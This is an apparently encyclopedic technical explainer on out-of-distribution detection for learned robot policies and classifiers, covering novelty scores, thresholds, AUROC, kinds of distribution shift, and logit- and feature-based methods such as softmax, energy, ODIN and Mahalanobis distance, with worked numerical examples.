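# Out-of-distribution detection for recognizing when a learned policy leaves its competence

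## What a novelty detector does and what it is for

A novelty detector is software that recognises when a running machine-learning system receives inputs that differ from its training data, a task called out-of-distribution detection. It gives each input a score that is higher the less the input resembles the training data, and raises an alarm when the score passes a limit. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, but similar methods are used in robots, vehicles and other systems that act on what they observe. In these systems, a mistake can cause a movement before anyone has seen the output.

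### Why a policy acts on unfamiliar inputs

A policy is a rule that maps what an agent observes to the action it takes. Engineers can write a policy by hand, as they do for a thermostat, but a learned policy comes from data. It is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with many parameters that training adjusts. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions, and training shifts the policy towards those that lead to more reward. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, write the resulting policy as a function π*: S → A, from the set of states to the set of actions. In imitation learning, training fits the network to recordings of someone doing the task well. According to Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, the most compelling results so far in general-purpose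 robot manipulation have come from large-scale imitation, with networks that turn sensor readings into control targets.

The training distribution is the process that produced a policy's training data. An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from that process and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from any other. Engineers normally test a policy on fresh data from the same source. The results show how it will perform in deployment, or real use, if deployment resembles training. Hodge and colleagues call that condition the closed-world assumption, and it soon fails for a robot in a street or a hospital. Policies also have a difficulty that image classifiers lack. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) point out in *OOD-RL-Bench* that each action alters the next state, so a policy helps to generate its own future inputs. One unusual turn can take a robot to a place where every later observation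 is unfamiliar too.

A policy network produces an action even for inputs unlike any in its training set. It takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by its parameters, adds them up, applies simple non-linear functions, and repeats this layer after layer until it has one raw output, or logit, per action. Any list of the right length yields logits. A common last step, the softmax, raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the results sum to 1 and look like probabilities. With logits of 2 for "left" and 0 for "right", the softmax gives "left" about 0.88. That figure depends only on the gap between the two logits. The calculation has no term for whether the input resembled the training data, and no output for "neither".

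The same thing happens to classifiers. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, observe that a network trained only to tell cats from dogs may confidently label an airplane as one of the two if the picture contains the features that separate them. A classifier can decline to give a label, but for a robot even standing still is an action, and on a road it may be a bad one. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, stress that a robot must always choose some action, even when a monitor signals that a learned component is outside its competence.

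Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) trace statisticians' interest in outliers back to 1969 in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Amodei and colleagues (2016) were early in describing the problem as one of AI safety, in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They considered a model trained on one distribution and deployed on another. They wanted it to perform well on the new distribution often, and to recognise when it was performing badly so that it could act conservatively or ask a human for input. Their running example was a cleaning robot trained on factory floors that uses the same harsh chemicals in an office, or washes an office pet with soap. In a more serious example, an agent running a power grid overloads it because it confidently but wrongly perceives a power shortage in some region.

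Amodei and colleagues had less to offer on what to do after detection. There may be no time to ask a human, and it may be unclear what to ask. Control theory had methods for deploying a conservative policy under uncertainty, but they knew of no work that combined these methods with detection of out-of-distribution failures. Working combinations now exist, at least on research robots.

### Score, threshold, response

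Suppose engineers train a delivery robot in the corridors of an office building. Its policy takes a camera image as input and chooses among forward, left, right and stop. One day its route takes it across a snow-covered courtyard. The smooth white ground produces much the same logits as a polished corridor floor, so the policy outputs "forward" with probability 0.97.

A novelty detector beside the policy would handle the image in three steps. It first computes a novelty score, s(x), for the image x. One simple score is the distance from the image's features (the network's activations in a late hidden layer) to those of the nearest training image. Suppose the snow image scores 6.

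The detector then compares the score with a threshold, τ, and raises an alarm if s(x) > τ. To set τ, the engineers had driven the robot through the corridors for an extra day and kept those images out of training as a calibration set. No calibration image scored above 4, so they set τ to 4.5. The score of 6 exceeds this threshold, so the detector raises an alarm.

The robot now has to respond, but the novelty score doesn't determine how. It could stop, which is harmless in a corridor but dangerous in the path of a snowplough. It could switch to a simpler hand-written program that backs the robot out the way it came, provided the wheel sensors still work on ice. Or it could send the image to a human operator and wait. The fallback needs its own safety case. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a delivery drone that must not respond to an alarm by landing on a busy road.

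*RAPT* (Munn, Tidd and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor with the same three parts that runs on a real humanoid robot, the Unitree G1. Fifty times a second, the monitor processes the robot's readings of its own body. A recurrent network, which carries memory from step to step, has learned from simulated normal runs to reconstruct these readings and estimate how much each one usually varies. Each reading's score is its negative log-likelihood under these estimates, which grows as the reading departs from its expected value, and faster for readings that normally hold steady.

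RAPT sets its thresholds from normal runs in simulation or on the robot. Three one-minute runs were enough for the hardware trials. It raises an alarm if any reading's score exceeds that reading's calibration maximum by more than five standard deviations, or if the average score over all readings passes a similar limit. The per-reading check matters because a fault often affects only a few joints and barely changes the average. An alarm can trigger a safe stop, a controlled fall or a recovery movement.

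The time available to respond depends on the system. *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (2026) describes a monitor that hands a walking robot over to a balancing policy when it predicts that the robot can no longer recover, or when that prediction is too uncertain. Under the strongest disturbances tested, the robot's torso hit the ground an average of 0.58 seconds after a high-confidence prediction of failure. That may be long enough to soften a fall, but it is too short to consult an operator.

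### Detection rate, false-alarm rate and AUROC

The delivery robot's detector now scores six test images. Three are ID images of corridors, which score 1, 2 and 4. The other three are OOD. A covered walkway that looks much like a corridor scores 3, a rainy car park scores 5, and the snowy courtyard scores 6. The detection rate is the share of OOD cases that raise an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of ID cases that do. Both depend on the threshold.

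| Threshold | OOD scores above it | Detection rate | ID scores above it | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 3, 5, 6 | 100% | 4 | 33% |
| 3.5 | 5, 6 | 67% | 4 | 33% |
| 4.5 | 5, 6 | 67% | none | 0% |

A threshold of 4.5 is better than 3.5 here because it catches the same images without flagging the corridor. Lowering it to 2.5 would also catch the walkway, but the robot would sometimes stop in an ordinary corridor.

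AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic) summarises the scores without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a random OOD case scores higher than a random ID case, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The six images make nine pairs of one OOD and one ID image, and the OOD image scores higher in eight of them. The exception is the walkway at 3 against the corridor at 4. The AUROC is therefore 8/9, or about 0.89. This probability equals the area under the receiver operating characteristic, the curve that plots detection rate against false-alarm rate as the threshold moves.

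A detector with a high AUROC can still miss many abnormal episodes at the threshold used in practice. In simulation, RAPT reached an average AUROC of 0.92, against 0.77 for the best rival method. Munn and colleagues then set each detector to raise a false alarm in only 0.5% of normal episodes. At that setting RAPT detected 72% of abnormal episodes and the rival 38%, so even RAPT missed more than a quarter of them. On the physical robot, RAPT detected 89% of 63 abnormal runs. That trial included only 15 normal runs, too few to confirm a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, because a single false alarm would give a rate of nearly 7%.

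The unit over which false alarms are counted matters as much as the rate. A monitor that checks fifty times a second makes 3,000 checks a minute, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per check produces about three false alarms a minute, too many for practical use. Munn and colleagues count by episode in their simulation benchmark. Hodge and colleagues advise engineers to state the requirement in numbers at the start of a project, as a false-alarm rate of X% at a detection rate of Y%, rather than use a phrase like "a robust detector".

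### Unfamiliar, wrong and costly

An alarm from a novelty detector means that an input is unfamiliar. Whoever deploys the policy usually wants to know whether it is about to act wrongly, and cares most about wrong actions that do damage. Discussions of novelty detection often fail to distinguish between unfamiliar inputs, wrong actions, and damaging ones.

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) formally distinguishes error monitoring from OOD detection. Let Ω(x) be the correct answer for input x and f(x) the network's answer. The network's scope is the set of inputs it answers correctly, D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}. A perfect error monitor raises an alarm exactly when x lies outside D_f, and a perfect OOD detector does so exactly when x lies outside the in-distribution set, D_ID. Retraining the network on the same data changes D_f but not D_ID,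 so a detector can be perfect at both tasks only if the two sets happen to coincide. For a policy there is seldom one correct action, so the counterpart of D_f is its competence, the set of situations in which it acts acceptably well.

A network can handle unfamiliar inputs correctly and fail on familiar ones. Guérin and colleagues brightened the test images of a standard ten-class dataset, and at a moderate setting the network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%. An alarm on every brightened image would therefore mostly have rejected correct answers. Hodge and colleagues describe a traffic-sign detector whose training settings give the best overall result but leave it unable to recognise one sign. That sign was in the training data, so a perfect OOD detector would raise no alarm when the vehicle passed one.

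A novelty score also does not measure how serious an error would be. In an example from Sinha and colleagues, a delivery drone fails to detect a distant bird of an unfamiliar breed and a nearby tree. The same component makes both errors, but only missing the tree is likely to cause a crash. The difference is due to distance and speed, which a score for the camera image does not take into account. False alarms also cause problems, since a delivery robot that stops at every new poster would not complete its deliveries.

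Despite these limitations, the main reason to build a novelty detector is that it needs only examples of normal operation, which every project has. An error detector needs examples of errors or some independent way to judge an action, and the failures that worry engineers most are often ones nobody has recorded. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) uses error detection for robot policies. It trains a visual detector on both successful and failed rollouts (complete runs of a policy) and adds a predictor that estimates the risk of failure from the action the policy proposes. This risk estimate is much closer to what a user wants to know, but the method requires a collection of failures, and the failure predictor is a learned model with a training distribution of its own. Amodei and colleagues had already warned that safety checks of this kind can fail silently on unfamiliar data.

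*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, a 2026 study of aircraft landing, describes a check for whether the network's internal activations contain the features its output normally relies on. If those features are missing, the system should discard the prediction, even if the image looks plausible and the output has high confidence.

Guérin and colleagues accept that a detector may have to be built from training data alone, but they object to how researchers evaluate it. Where labelled test data exist, anyone can check which inputs the network got wrong, so they see no good reason to score a safety monitor on whether it recognises inputs from other data sets. That criticism is hard to answer for classifiers. It is harder to act on for policies, because whether an action was wrong may only become clear many steps later.

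### Families of novelty score

Most novelty scores need only ID data, and they differ in what they measure.

- Output-based scores use the policy's or classifier's own logits, for instance the highest softmax probability with its sign flipped, so that an uncertain output counts as unfamiliar.
- Feature-based scores measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training data.
- Likelihood scores come from a generative model, a network that learns how probable each possible input is, and treat improbable inputs as novel.
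- Corrected likelihood scores adjust that probability, for example by comparing two models or allowing for how complex the input is, because the raw figure can rate foreign data as more familiar than the training data.
- Dynamics scores predict the next state from the current state and action, and rise when the prediction is wrong or when several predictors disagree.
- Action-support scores suit policies that learn from a fixed log of past behaviour, and rise when the log holds little evidence about the proposed action.
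- Batch and stream tests pool many inputs to find a shift too slight to show in any single one.

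## Deciding which kinds of shift should raise an alarm

Before choosing a detection score, a builder has to estimate how closely the problem inputs are likely to resemble the training data, because that largely determines how hard they are to detect. The builder also has to decide which shifts leave the correct output unchanged, because the policy should handle many of those without an alarm.

### Near and far OOD

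Near OOD data closely resembles the training data, and far OOD data clearly differs from it. Winkens and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, separated the two because the choice of outliers for testing a detector is subjective and depends on the task.

*Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) illustrates the difference with a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes such as flowers, fish and household devices. Photographs of house numbers are far OOD for this classifier, and several methods at the time detected them with an AUROC close to 0.99. Images from CIFAR-10, a related set with ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks, are near OOD, and the best AUROC on them was about 0.85.

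Researchers draw the line between near and far in several ways. Winkens and colleagues proposed a number, the confusion log probability. As *Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection* (2022) computes it, an ensemble of classifiers processes every image x in the OOD set D. Let c_k(x) be the probability of training class k for that image, averaged over the ensemble. Then

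CLP_k = log( (1/|D|) Σ c_k(x) ), with the sum over all x in D.

The natural log of the ensemble's average probability for class k is about −4.6 when that probability is 1% and about −9.2 when it is 0.01%. The 2022 study drops the minus sign and takes the smallest and largest values over all the training classes. It labels a pair of datasets far if both values are above 6.5, near if both are below, and "near & far" if one is on each side. A value of 6.5 corresponds to an average probability of about 0.15%, and a different cut-off would relabel some pairs.

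Other benchmarks rely on their designers' judgement to separate near from far OOD. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) sort the outliers for CIFAR by content, but they sort those for a larger collection with 1,000 classes by how well existing detectors perform on them, so near OOD is harder by definition for the larger collection. Papers can also disagree about the labels. *OpenOOD v1.5* counts CIFAR-100 as near OOD for a network trained on CIFAR-10, while *FlowCon* (2024) calls the same pair a mixture of near and far because the two collections share some classes.

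Whether a shift is near or far depends on the training set, so swapping the training and test datasets changes the result. Fort and colleagues fine-tuned a convolutional network on CIFAR-100 and tested it on CIFAR-10, which gave an AUROC of 0.82. The same architecture reached 0.96 when they swapped the datasets. Both tests used the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features lie from the nearest class average, allowing for how much the features normally vary.

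The largest gain came from pre-training. Fort and colleagues used a vision transformer, a different type of network, pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, which has some 21,000 classes. After further training on CIFAR-100, it separated CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 0.96, the same score the researchers reached when they sorted a sample of the images themselves. But ImageNet-21k includes airplanes, cats and trucks, so the "unfamiliar" classes were new only to the last stage of training. A network trained only on a robot's own logs lacks this earlier exposure. Fort and colleagues also found that a single labelled image from each OOD class raised the AUROC to 0.987, which is useful to a builder who can name the likely OOD classes in advance.

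Near-OOD inputs can still defeat a detector. Li and colleagues trained a network on three CIFAR-10 classes, airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. The training task had not required the network to tell dogs from cats, so the two had very similar features. A builder who expects near-OOD inputs should therefore consider what the policy had to tell apart during training, as well as which inputs it was trained on.

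### Semantic and covariate shift

A semantic shift changes what the input is. In classification, it brings in classes that the training data lacked, so every answer the network can give is wrong. A covariate shift changes how the input looks but leaves the right answer the same. The distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, while the distribution of the correct label y for a given input x, p(y|x), stays fixed. Hodge and colleagues give the examples of a vision model that learned from daytime images and has to work at night, and of a failing camera that produces blurred images.

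Inputs in each of these categories can be near the training data or far from it. A cartoon of a dog looks very different from a photograph of one, but the correct label is still "dog". A viola looks almost exactly like a violin, but a network that has a label for violins and none for violas cannot label it correctly.

Under a covariate shift, the labels don't change and a correct answer is still available to the network, so improving the network is often better than raising an alarm. To decide between the two, a builder can darken or blur a labelled test set and measure how often the network is still right. This doesn't work for a new class, because the network has no right answer to give.

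### ImageNet-OOD

Many test sets for image detectors mix the two shifts. Their new classes come from a different source than the training images, so a detector can score well by responding to the change of source. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) introduces a test set designed to separate the effects. Its ID data is ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Its OOD images come from the larger parent collection, ImageNet-21K, which was gathered in the same way.

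ImageNet-OOD builds a test set of new classes from the larger ImageNet collection. Removing the 1,000 known classes was not enough, because many of the remaining classes overlap with them. The paper also removes every class broader or narrower than a known one, such as "frozen dessert", which includes the known class "ice cream". It removes everything filed under "organism", because the word hierarchy behind ImageNet misses some overlaps there and doesn't, for example, place "cattle" under "herbivore". It also removes classes that a network might reasonably treat as variants of known ones. A network trained to tell dogs from vehicles may in effect have learned to tell animals from vehicles, so a cat is arguably a covariate shift rather than a new class.

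The last step was to compare images by eye to find overlaps such as the class "aqualung", where almost every picture shows a scuba diver, which is a known class. After 20 hours of selection and six of review, 31,807 images in 637 classes remained. Earlier test sets contain such overlaps. ImageNet-O, for example, has a class "pastry dough" although ImageNet-1K has "dough". OpenImage-O, whose images were picked by hand from another source, has the opposite weakness, because its new classes also differ in style.

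Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky tested nine scores on 13 convolutional networks, and the table shows four of the scores. The softmax score is the oldest and simplest. The maximum logit uses the highest raw output, the energy score combines all the logits into one number, and ViM combines the logits with a measure of how unusual the features are. The last three columns give the share of correctly classified images that the detector rejects at the threshold that catches 75% of the ImageNet-OOD images. In order, they cover ordinary photographs, corrupted photographs, and drawings, toys and other renditions of known classes.

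| Score | AUROC on OpenImage-O | AUROC on ImageNet-OOD | Ordinary images rejected | Corrupted images rejected | Renditions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.846 | 0.798 | 18% | 54% | 42% |
| Maximum logit | 0.879 | 0.805 | 18% | 66% | 59% |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.799 | 19% | 67% | 61% |
| ViM | 0.889 | 0.798 | 22% | 85% | 69% |

ViM beat softmax by 0.043 on OpenImage-O but had no advantage on ImageNet-OOD. The maximum logit kept about a fifth of its lead. ASH-B, which simplifies the activations of a late layer, was the best score on OpenImage-O, but it went from 0.055 ahead of softmax to 0.003 behind on ImageNet-OOD. No score beat softmax by more than 0.009 there. The newer scores also rejected many more correct answers once the images changed in style.

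The shrinking lead alone doesn't prove that the newer scores were responding to covariate shift, since the two test sets also contain different classes. A second experiment supports the covariate-shift explanation. The researchers grouped renditions of known classes and images of new classes by their distance from the nearest ImageNet-1K image, as measured by a separate network. At similar distances, the energy score and ViM detected the renditions more easily than the new classes. For softmax, the difference was not statistically significant.

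The researchers then ran the detectors on networks with random weights. Such a network has no training distribution, so nothing should count as unfamiliar and the AUROC should be about 0.5. The detectors nevertheless marked heavily blurred images as OOD and noisy ones as ID. These scores therefore depend partly on the image and the network's architecture, regardless of what the network has learned.

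ImageNet-OOD contains no living things, which make up a large part of ImageNet-1K, and the main experiments did not include transformers. The results show that the advantage of newer scores on one kind of benchmark was mostly an artefact, but they do not rule out a score that beats softmax at recognising new classes.

### Full-spectrum detection

ImageNet-OOD excludes covariate shift from the test as far as possible. Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022) include it in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* and count every covariate-shifted input as ID. They argue that machine learning aims to generalise beyond the training data, so a detector shouldn't reject a familiar object because it appears in a new style.

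Yang, Zhou and Liu's simplest benchmark uses a network trained to read handwritten digits. In the conventional test, the ID images are more digits from the same collection, and the near-OOD images come from two other collections, one of clothing. Softmax reached an average AUROC of 0.96. When they added digits from another handwritten collection and from photographs of house numbers to the ID side, the AUROC fell to 0.36. A value below 0.5 means that the added digits usually received higher novelty scores than the clothing and the other OOD images. The house-number collection serves as far OOD for a CIFAR-100 network, so whether its images count as ID or OOD depends on the task.

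They also scored images using only the averages and spreads of the network's first-layer activations, which mostly reflect style. On the conventional benchmark, this score reached an AUROC of 0.998 for near OOD, higher than every established detector they compared. A detector could therefore do well on that benchmark without any information about which digit or object an image showed.

Their own score tries to cancel the style. With signs flipped so that higher means less familiar, it is

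s(x) = log p(x_n) − log p(x),

where p(x) is the estimated probability of the image's late features and p(x_n) that of its first-layer statistics. If content and style are independent, p(x) is the product of a content term and a style term, and the subtraction leaves only the content. The score raised near-OOD AUROC on the full-spectrum digits from 0.36 to 0.88.

The corrected score did slightly worse than softmax on the conventional digit test. On a third benchmark, a network learned to recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays from one Spanish region, with X-rays from other hospitals counted as ID. The corrected score separated these from CT scans and bone X-rays with an AUROC of 0.97, against 0.22 for softmax, but its AUROC was only 0.53 for small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. A score that discards style can lose the easiest evidence that a photograph of a truck is not an X-ray.

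Full-spectrum detection treats a covariate-shifted input as in-distribution even when the network gets it wrong. An error monitor would reject such an input, which is closer to what the operator of a policy needs. Deciding whether a covariate shift should raise an alarm therefore requires measuring how the policy performs under that shift. The detector should tolerate the shift where the policy still acts acceptably and raise an alarm where it doesn't.

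### Sensory shifts and dynamics shifts

An agent can also meet a dynamics shift, which rarely matters in image classification. At each step the world is in some state s, the agent receives an observation o that depends on s, and its action a leads to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). A sensory shift changes how the state produces the observation, as when dirt covers a lens or an engineer fits a new camera. A dynamics shift changes P, as when a robot carries a heavier load than any in training.

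Some authors in reinforcement learning call a dynamics shift "semantic". Here the word means a change in what the input is, as it does in classification, because a dynamics shift can leave the input unchanged.

A sensory shift usually behaves like a covariate shift, since the right action depends on the state of the world, which the shift leaves unchanged. The exception is a shift that destroys information. A driver in thick fog should slow down even if the road ahead is empty, because they can't see it.

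A dynamics shift is nearly the reverse of a covariate shift. The observations can look ordinary while the right action for them changes, so in the earlier notation p(y|x) changes and p(x) at first does not. A score for single images will miss the shift until wrong actions have carried the agent into unusual states. The dynamics scores are meant to detect it earlier.

A car with a driving policy trained on dry daytime roads in one European country might later encounter darkness, a new road sign and ice on its brakes.

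Driving at night is a covariate shift and, for the agent, a sensory one, because the lanes and the other cars are where they would be by day. Engineers should therefore first measure how the policy drives on recorded or simulated night roads. If it drives well, an alarm would only be a nuisance, and they can add night images to the calibration set. However, this will probably raise the threshold, so some OOD inputs that used to trigger an alarm will no longer do so. If the policy drives badly at night, they should keep the alarm until they have retrained it.

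The new sign is a semantic shift. Hodge and colleagues use a similar case, a Chinese traffic sign in front of a vehicle built for the European market, as an example of an input outside the operational design domain, the conditions for which engineers make their safety claims. An alarm is right if the sign could change what the car must do, and since the car can't read it, the cautious assumption is that it could. But the sign is also near OOD. It has a post, a border and a symbol like the signs in the training data, and it fills only a small part of the image. Of the three, it is the most likely to be missed by an image score, though it is clearly visible.

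Ice on a car's brakes is a dynamics shift that should raise an alarm, even though it leaves the camera image unchanged. Suppose the ice cuts the car's deceleration from 7 m/s² to 2 m/s². Stopping distance is v²/2a, where v is speed and a is deceleration, so at 50 km/h it grows from about 14 metres to about 48. A policy that learned to brake 20 metres before a crossing will enter the crossing before the car stops. A monitor that predicts the car's speed from the brake command would detect the error soon after braking begins, but the car may already be too close to the crossing to stop. A light brake test at the start of the trip would expose the fault while the car still has room to stop.

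## Scoring inputs with the policy's own outputs and features

For every observation, a policy network computes features and, if it chooses from a fixed list of actions, logits. Several well-known novelty scores use only these numbers and leave the trained network unchanged. Researchers designed these scores for image classifiers, so a builder has to know how well they work for a policy.

### Policies as classifiers

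A policy that chooses among discrete actions has the form of a classifier, with one logit per action instead of one per class. Imitation learning also trains it like a classifier, with the demonstrator's action as the label. An engineer can therefore compute any out-of-distribution score designed for classifiers on such a policy.

A policy's top probability can be low even on a familiar input, because a situation may allow several good actions, whereas a photograph usually has one right label. Suppose the delivery robot reaches a junction where left and right are equally short routes. It passed this junction hundreds of times in training, and its logits for forward, left, right and stop are (0, 5, 5, 0). The softmax gives left and right about 0.50 each. In the snowy courtyard the logits are (4.6, 0, 0, 0), and "forward" gets 0.97. A detector that treats a low top probability as a sign of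 novelty would rate the junction as less familiar than the courtyard. Reinforcement learning can make this worse, because engineers often add a small reward for varied actions to keep the agent exploring, which spreads the probabilities even in familiar states.

Some agents have no logits. In Q-learning, the network outputs one Q-value per action, an estimate of the total future reward after taking that action, and the agent picks the action with the highest value. Q-values look like logits, but their scale comes from the rewards. If an engineer multiplies every reward by ten, the best action stays the same, but a softmax over the Q-values becomes far more confident. Q-values also depend on how much reward lies ahead. A robot might have Q-values of (9, 8, 8, 8) one step from its goal and (2, 1, 1, 1) at the start of its route, so a score that treats low outputs as a sign of unfamiliar input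 would flag the start of every trip.

Policies that output continuous commands, such as joint angles, may have no per-action outputs, but scores based on features still apply to them.

### Scores from the logits

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed the maximum softmax probability. Write f_k(x) for the logit of class or action k. The engineer computes the softmax probabilities, takes the largest and flips its sign:

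s(x) = −max_k p_k(x), where p_k(x) = exp(f_k(x)) / Σ_j exp(f_j(x)).

The score works when a network gives its top answer a lower probability on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones, even if the probabilities are inaccurate. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a network that classifies handwritten digits, and its average confidence was 91%. The AUROC for separating noise from digits was still 0.90, because real digits usually got even higher confidence.

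The score separated CIFAR-10 images from photographs of scenes with an AUROC of 0.95. The AUROC was 0.75 for a classifier trained on 15 newsgroup topics and tested on five others, and only 0.61 for a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text and tested on blog posts. Hendrycks and Gimpel also used the score to separate right answers from wrong ones on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, with an AUROC of 0.93. In 2021, Salehi and colleagues still described the score as a baseline that is hard to beat.

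The softmax depends only on the gaps between logits, and two other scores also use their level. The maximum logit is s(x) = −max_k f_k(x). The energy score, which Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, introduced for this purpose, is

s(x) = −T log Σ_k exp(f_k(x)/T),

where T is a constant called the temperature. Liu and colleagues found that T = 1 works well, so there is nothing to tune. Both scores assume that familiar inputs produce larger logits.

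An input with logits (10, 2, 2) and another with logits (3, −5, −5) both have a top probability of 0.9993, because the second set is the first with 7 subtracted from each number. Their maximum-logit scores are −10 and −3, and their energies are within 0.001 of those values because the largest logit dominates the sum of exponentials in the energy formula. Both scores are higher for the second input, which indicates that it is less familiar. Liu and colleagues report a real case from a CIFAR-10 network, in which an ordinary test image and a photograph of a house number had top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99 but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

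The maximum-logit and energy scores differ by at most the logarithm of the number of outputs, which is about 1.4 for four actions and 6.9 for 1,000 classes. This helps explain why their results are often close. Both handle the delivery robot's junction better than the softmax score does. Having two equally good actions lowers the energy, which is −5.7 at the junction and −4.6 in the courtyard.

It is less clear why the level of the logits should reflect familiarity. Adding the same number to every logit of an input leaves the softmax, and therefore the training loss, unchanged. Liu and colleagues argue that training lowers the energy of the training data because it raises the correct logit, the largest term in the sum. But ordinary training includes no unfamiliar inputs, so nothing in the loss directly keeps their energy high. The evidence for the score is therefore mostly empirical.

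Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned the network to give high energy to a large collection of other web images. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, this raised the average detection rate for a CIFAR-10 network from 67% to 97%. But training on outliers can reduce accuracy under covariate shift. Li and colleagues found that a related method, which trains the network to give every class equal probability on outliers, reduced that accuracy by more than 10%. This loss may be unacceptable if the policy must work at night as well as by day.

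Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, kept the softmax but changed its inputs. Their method, ODIN, has three steps:

1. Divide every logit by a large temperature, such as T = 1,000, before applying the softmax. Call the largest resulting probability S(x; T).
2. Compute how log S changes with each pixel, and shift every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that raises it: x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ log S(x; T)).
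3. Run the shifted image through the network and use s(x) = −S(x̃; T).

The first step helps because familiar classes often resemble each other. Suppose a photograph of a dog gives logits of 10 for dog, 8 for cat and −6 for truck, while an unfamiliar image gives 6, 1 and 1. The ordinary softmax gives the dog a top probability of only 0.88, because the cat logit is close, and gives the unfamiliar image 0.99. At a very high temperature, the ranking depends almost entirely on the average gap between the top logit and the others. That gap is 9 for the dog and 5 for the unfamiliar image, so the dog correctly ranks higher. The score still ignores the overall level of the logits at any temperature, so (10, 2, 2) and (3, −5, −5) tie.

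The second step relies on an observation by Liang and colleagues. When a familiar and an unfamiliar image have the same softmax score, the familiar one's score tends to be more sensitive to changes in the pixels, so the same small shift raises it more.

ODIN raised the detection rate from 65% to 96%, at a false-alarm rate of 5%, when the network was trained on CIFAR-10 and the OOD data were cropped images from a larger collection. It helped very little on near OOD data. When Liang and colleagues trained the same type of network on 80 CIFAR-100 classes and tested it on the other 20, the detection rate rose only from 16% to 19%.

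These results also depended on examples of the OOD data the detector would face, because Liang and colleagues chose T and ε using 1,000 held-out images from each OOD collection. They report, however, that the choice of collection appeared to matter little. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) changed the second step so that choosing ε needs no OOD data. On a robot, the amount of computation may also matter, because ODIN needs two passes through the network and one gradient calculation for each observation.

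### Distances between features

Feature-based scores replace the question of how sure the network is with a measurement of distance. The best known uses the Mahalanobis distance, which Kimin Lee and colleagues applied to neural networks in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018). The engineer runs the training data through the network and records the feature vector z of each input. From these vectors the engineer computes an average μ_c for each class c, and one covariance matrix Σ, which describes how features vary around their class averages. The score for a new input is its squared distance to the nearest class:

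s(x) = min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c).

The method assumes that the features of each class form a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud, that all the clouds have the same shape, and that unfamiliar inputs fall outside them.

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ divides each deviation by the variance in that direction. Suppose one class is centred on (0, 0) and has two uncorrelated features with variances 4 and 0.25. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both at Euclidean distance 2 from the centre, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are 2²/4 = 1 and 2²/0.25 = 16. The first point is one standard deviation from the centre, which is ordinary, while the second is four standard deviations away.

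Lee and colleagues computed the distance at every layer and added an input shift like ODIN's. *Igeood* (2022) describes the full method as also using a logistic regression, trained on a mixture of ID and OOD examples, to learn a weight for each layer. A builder without OOD examples has to choose the weights some other way or use a single layer. *Igeood* also notes that the covariance matrix often has no inverse because some features are redundant, so implementations use an approximate one called the pseudo-inverse.

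If a policy has no natural classes, one can group the training data by the action the policy took, or drop the classes and measure the distance to the average of all the training data. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) found that the version without classes detected OOD images about as well as the class-based version, which makes it convenient for policies with continuous actions.

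Ren and colleagues introduced a variant for near OOD in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021). Their relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts a second distance, which ignores the classes:

s(x) = min_c [MD_c(z) − MD_0(z)].

Here MD_c is the squared distance to class c, as before, and MD_0 is the squared distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data. In directions where the classes don't differ, the two terms nearly cancel. Ren and colleagues tested the score on images, written customer requests and genetic sequences, where it improved AUROC by up to 15%.

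A small example shows both the benefit and the cost. Two equally common classes are centered at (−3, 0) and (3, 0), and both features have variance 1 within each class. Over all the data, the first feature has variance 10 and the second has variance 1. The table compares three inputs.

| Input | Squared distance to nearest class | Squared distance to all data | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
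| (3, 0), the centre of a class | 0 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| (0, 0), halfway between the classes | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| (3, 4), off to one side | 16 | 16.9 | −0.9 |

The relative distance detects the input that lies between the classes, as a near-OOD input might. But it gives the third input the same score as a perfectly typical one, because the third input is unusual only in a direction that doesn't separate the classes. Relative Mahalanobis also needs real classes, because with only one class the two distances are identical and every score is zero.

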